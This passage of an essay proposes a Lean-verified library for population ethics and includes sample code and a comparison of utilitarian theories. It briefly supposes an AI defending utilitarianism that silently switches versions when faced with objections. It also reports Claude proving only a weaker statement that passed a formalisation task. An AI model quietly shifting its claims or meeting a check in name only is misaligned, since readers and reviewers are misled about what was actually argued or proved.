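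This preparation mattered most for giving AI systems well-defined problems and letting other people confirm the solutions. It doesn't explain how AI models became so good at finding proofs. Many of OpenAI's October papers came without any Lean code, and Liam Price needed only the statement of Erdős problem 1196 to get a proof from a chatbot, though he got that statement from Bloom's list.

### What ethics could copy

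Clay and Ontiveros argue that philosophers should spend significant effort developing AI tools, because such tools would speed up philosophical progress and would be more useful if philosophers helped build them. Existing websites show how philosophy papers relate to each other, and Clay and Ontiveros want tools that show which individual claims support, imply or contradict which others. Other tools would translate arguments into formal logic and work out their consequences. Ideally, these would cover every philosophically relevant claim and apply hundreds of logics. Clay and Ontiveros are not sure this is feasible, but they think a more limited version would still be very useful.

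Population ethics would be a good place to start, because philosophers have already published exact conditions and theorems about them. A library could collect these in Lean, with every theorem listing the conditions it assumes. Such a library might have saved Michael Dickens some time when Claude produced an "impossibility proof" that turned out to be a special case of Amartya Sen's 1970 result. Reviewers would approve an entry if it stated a condition accurately, whether or not they thought the condition was true.

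The library could also support a project like Tao's. Suppose it contained 30 conditions on how to rank populations. There would be about 174,000 ways to choose five or fewer of them. For each choice, contributors would look for either a proof that the conditions conflict or a ranking that satisfies them all. One ranking could settle thousands of cases. Total utilitarianism, for example, would settle every combination drawn from the conditions it satisfies. Some cases might be very hard, but people and AI systems could work on them separately, and Lean could check the answers.

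It would also help if philosophers agreed on exact statements of the main positions. A critic who claims to refute utilitarianism may have refuted only one version of it, and an AI system trained to defend the theory could switch versions without saying so when faced with an objection. Exact statements would make the switch easy to notice.

For arguments that are not proofs, philosophers could keep public records that list each premise, its support and the objections to it separately. Clay and Ontiveros's own system, Pensatura, already stores arguments in roughly this way. A record of the nine-step proof would list the lexical totalist's objection under Quantity, and Thornley's argument about tiny risks as a reply to that objection. If someone found a flaw in Thornley's argument, readers could see that it no longer answered the objection without rechecking everything else.

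A moral argument can't be split up as completely as a proof can. Once Lean has verified a five-line step, nobody has to think about it again. But someone might accept Quantity when they consider it alone, then reject it after seeing that it leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, and reflective equilibrium allows this. Strangers could check the logic and the factual claims one at a time, but someone would still have to judge the premises in light of the whole argument.

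### One entry, worked out

Consider the principle that adding a happy person does not make an outcome worse. An entry in the library might begin with two versions of it:

```
abbrev Population := Multiset ℤ

def AtLeastAsGoodVersion
    (atLeastAsGood : Population → Population → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ (p : Population) (w : ℤ), 0 < w →
    atLeastAsGood (Multiset.cons w p) p

def NotWorseVersion
    (atLeastAsGood : Population → Population → Prop) : Prop :=
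  ∀ (p : Population) (w : ℤ), 0 < w →
    atLeastAsGood p (Multiset.cons w p) →
    atLeastAsGood (Multiset.cons w p) p
```

The first line describes a population as a collection of whole numbers, one for each person's lifetime welfare, with negative numbers for bad lives. `Multiset.cons w p` is population p with one more person, at level w. The first version makes the larger population at least as good as the original, while the second only rules out the original being better.

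These two versions are equivalent if any two populations can be compared. But some people think creating a happy person makes the world neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good as before. They can accept the second version and reject the first. This matters in the mere addition paradox, where A+ is A plus some extra people with good lives, and B is better than A+. If A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A. If A+ is merely not worse than A, it follows only that A is not better than B.

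The two versions also differ when more than one person is added. Applied repeatedly, the first implies that adding a million happy people, one at a time, leaves things at least as good as before. The second doesn't imply this, because a series of changes can each be "not worse" and still lead to a worse outcome. Supporters of the second version would need to decide whether they meant adding one person or any number.

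They would also need to decide what "happy" means. The code counts any welfare level above 0, which includes lives barely worth living. Suppose one person lives at level 10 and someone at level 3 joins them:

| Theory | Value before | Value after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 10 | 13 | Better |
| Average utilitarianism | 10 | 6.5 | Worse |
| Critical-level theory, with a threshold of 4.5 | 5.5 | 4 | Worse |

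If "happy" meant level 5 or above, critical-level theory would satisfy the principle, but average utilitarianism still would not. Reviewers could use cases like these to test an entry, much as contributors to Formal Conjectures prove easy facts about new definitions. If a proposed wording implied that total utilitarianism violates the principle, the entry would contain a mistake.

Some choices are harder to see, such as the code's treatment of populations as identical if their numbers match, even if they consist of different people. A philosopher could not use this definition to state the view that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for some particular person. As with Quantity, using whole numbers rules out a scale with higher and lower goods.

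Any competent Lean user could check that the code matches its English description. It would be sensible to ask at least one defender of the principle and one critic whether that description matches what philosophers mean. If they disagreed, the library could keep several versions under different names, as Formal Conjectures already encourages for ambiguous problems.

Bloom could choose by himself between readings of an Erdős problem because a poor choice did little harm and other users could point it out. If governments or AI companies came to rely on a moral library, people would care much more about who its reviewers were. That is another reason to limit reviewers to judging whether a statement is accurate.

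### Doubts about a moral library

The library might favour theories that are easy to formalise. Formalising total utilitarianism only requires adding up numbers, whereas formalising a theory based on treating people with respect requires a definition of respect. Formal Conjectures has a similar bias. Number theory and combinatorics account for over half of its statements, partly because mathlib covers what they need. The available statements then influenced which problems AI research addressed, since DeepMind's strongest system attempted only the 353 open Erdős problems already stated in Lean.

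In ethics, readers might mistake a large number of theorems about total utilitarianism for evidence that it is true. The Isabelle version of Gewirth's argument shows that theories about rights can be formalised too. The library could also include prose entries for views that nobody has formalised. This would reduce the bias towards views with many theorems, but probably not eliminate it, because people and AI systems would still do more with the entries that a machine can check.

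Philosophers may never agree on what words like "good" mean, but they can prove many theorems without agreeing. The laws in the Equational Theories Project were about an unspecified operation. The code above likewise leaves `atLeastAsGood` undefined, so a theorem about it holds for every meaning of "good" that satisfies the conditions. Philosophers will still disagree when someone applies the theorem to a real decision and has to say whose welfare counts and how to measure it. The library could help them state that disagreement more precisely, but it could not resolve it.

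Better AI might also make all this work unnecessary. In 2026, an AI system formalised two famous proofs about packing spheres. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, it relied on a plan people had prepared for the 8-dimensional proof, but worked directly from the original paper for the 24-dimensional one. Most recent additions to Formal Conjectures also involved AI tools. Philosophers who spent years translating published proofs into Lean by hand would probably be wasting their time.

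AI has been less reliable at choosing definitions. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* describes an expert's review of a geometry theorem that Claude formalised. Lean accepted the proof, but Claude invented unnecessary definitions. Where it should have proved that two quantities are equal, it proved only that if one is zero, so is the other. That was enough for the task but of little use to anyone else. Newer models may do better, but totalists and their critics would still have to judge whether even a perfect draft states their disagreement fairly.

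That agreement is worth seeking early. The Navier–Stokes statement was more convincing because people wrote it before OpenAI had a proof. Philosophers already know what Quantity implies, but they could agree on the wording of new conditions before asking AI systems what those imply. Anyone who disliked the result could still reject a condition, but would find it harder to claim they had never meant it.
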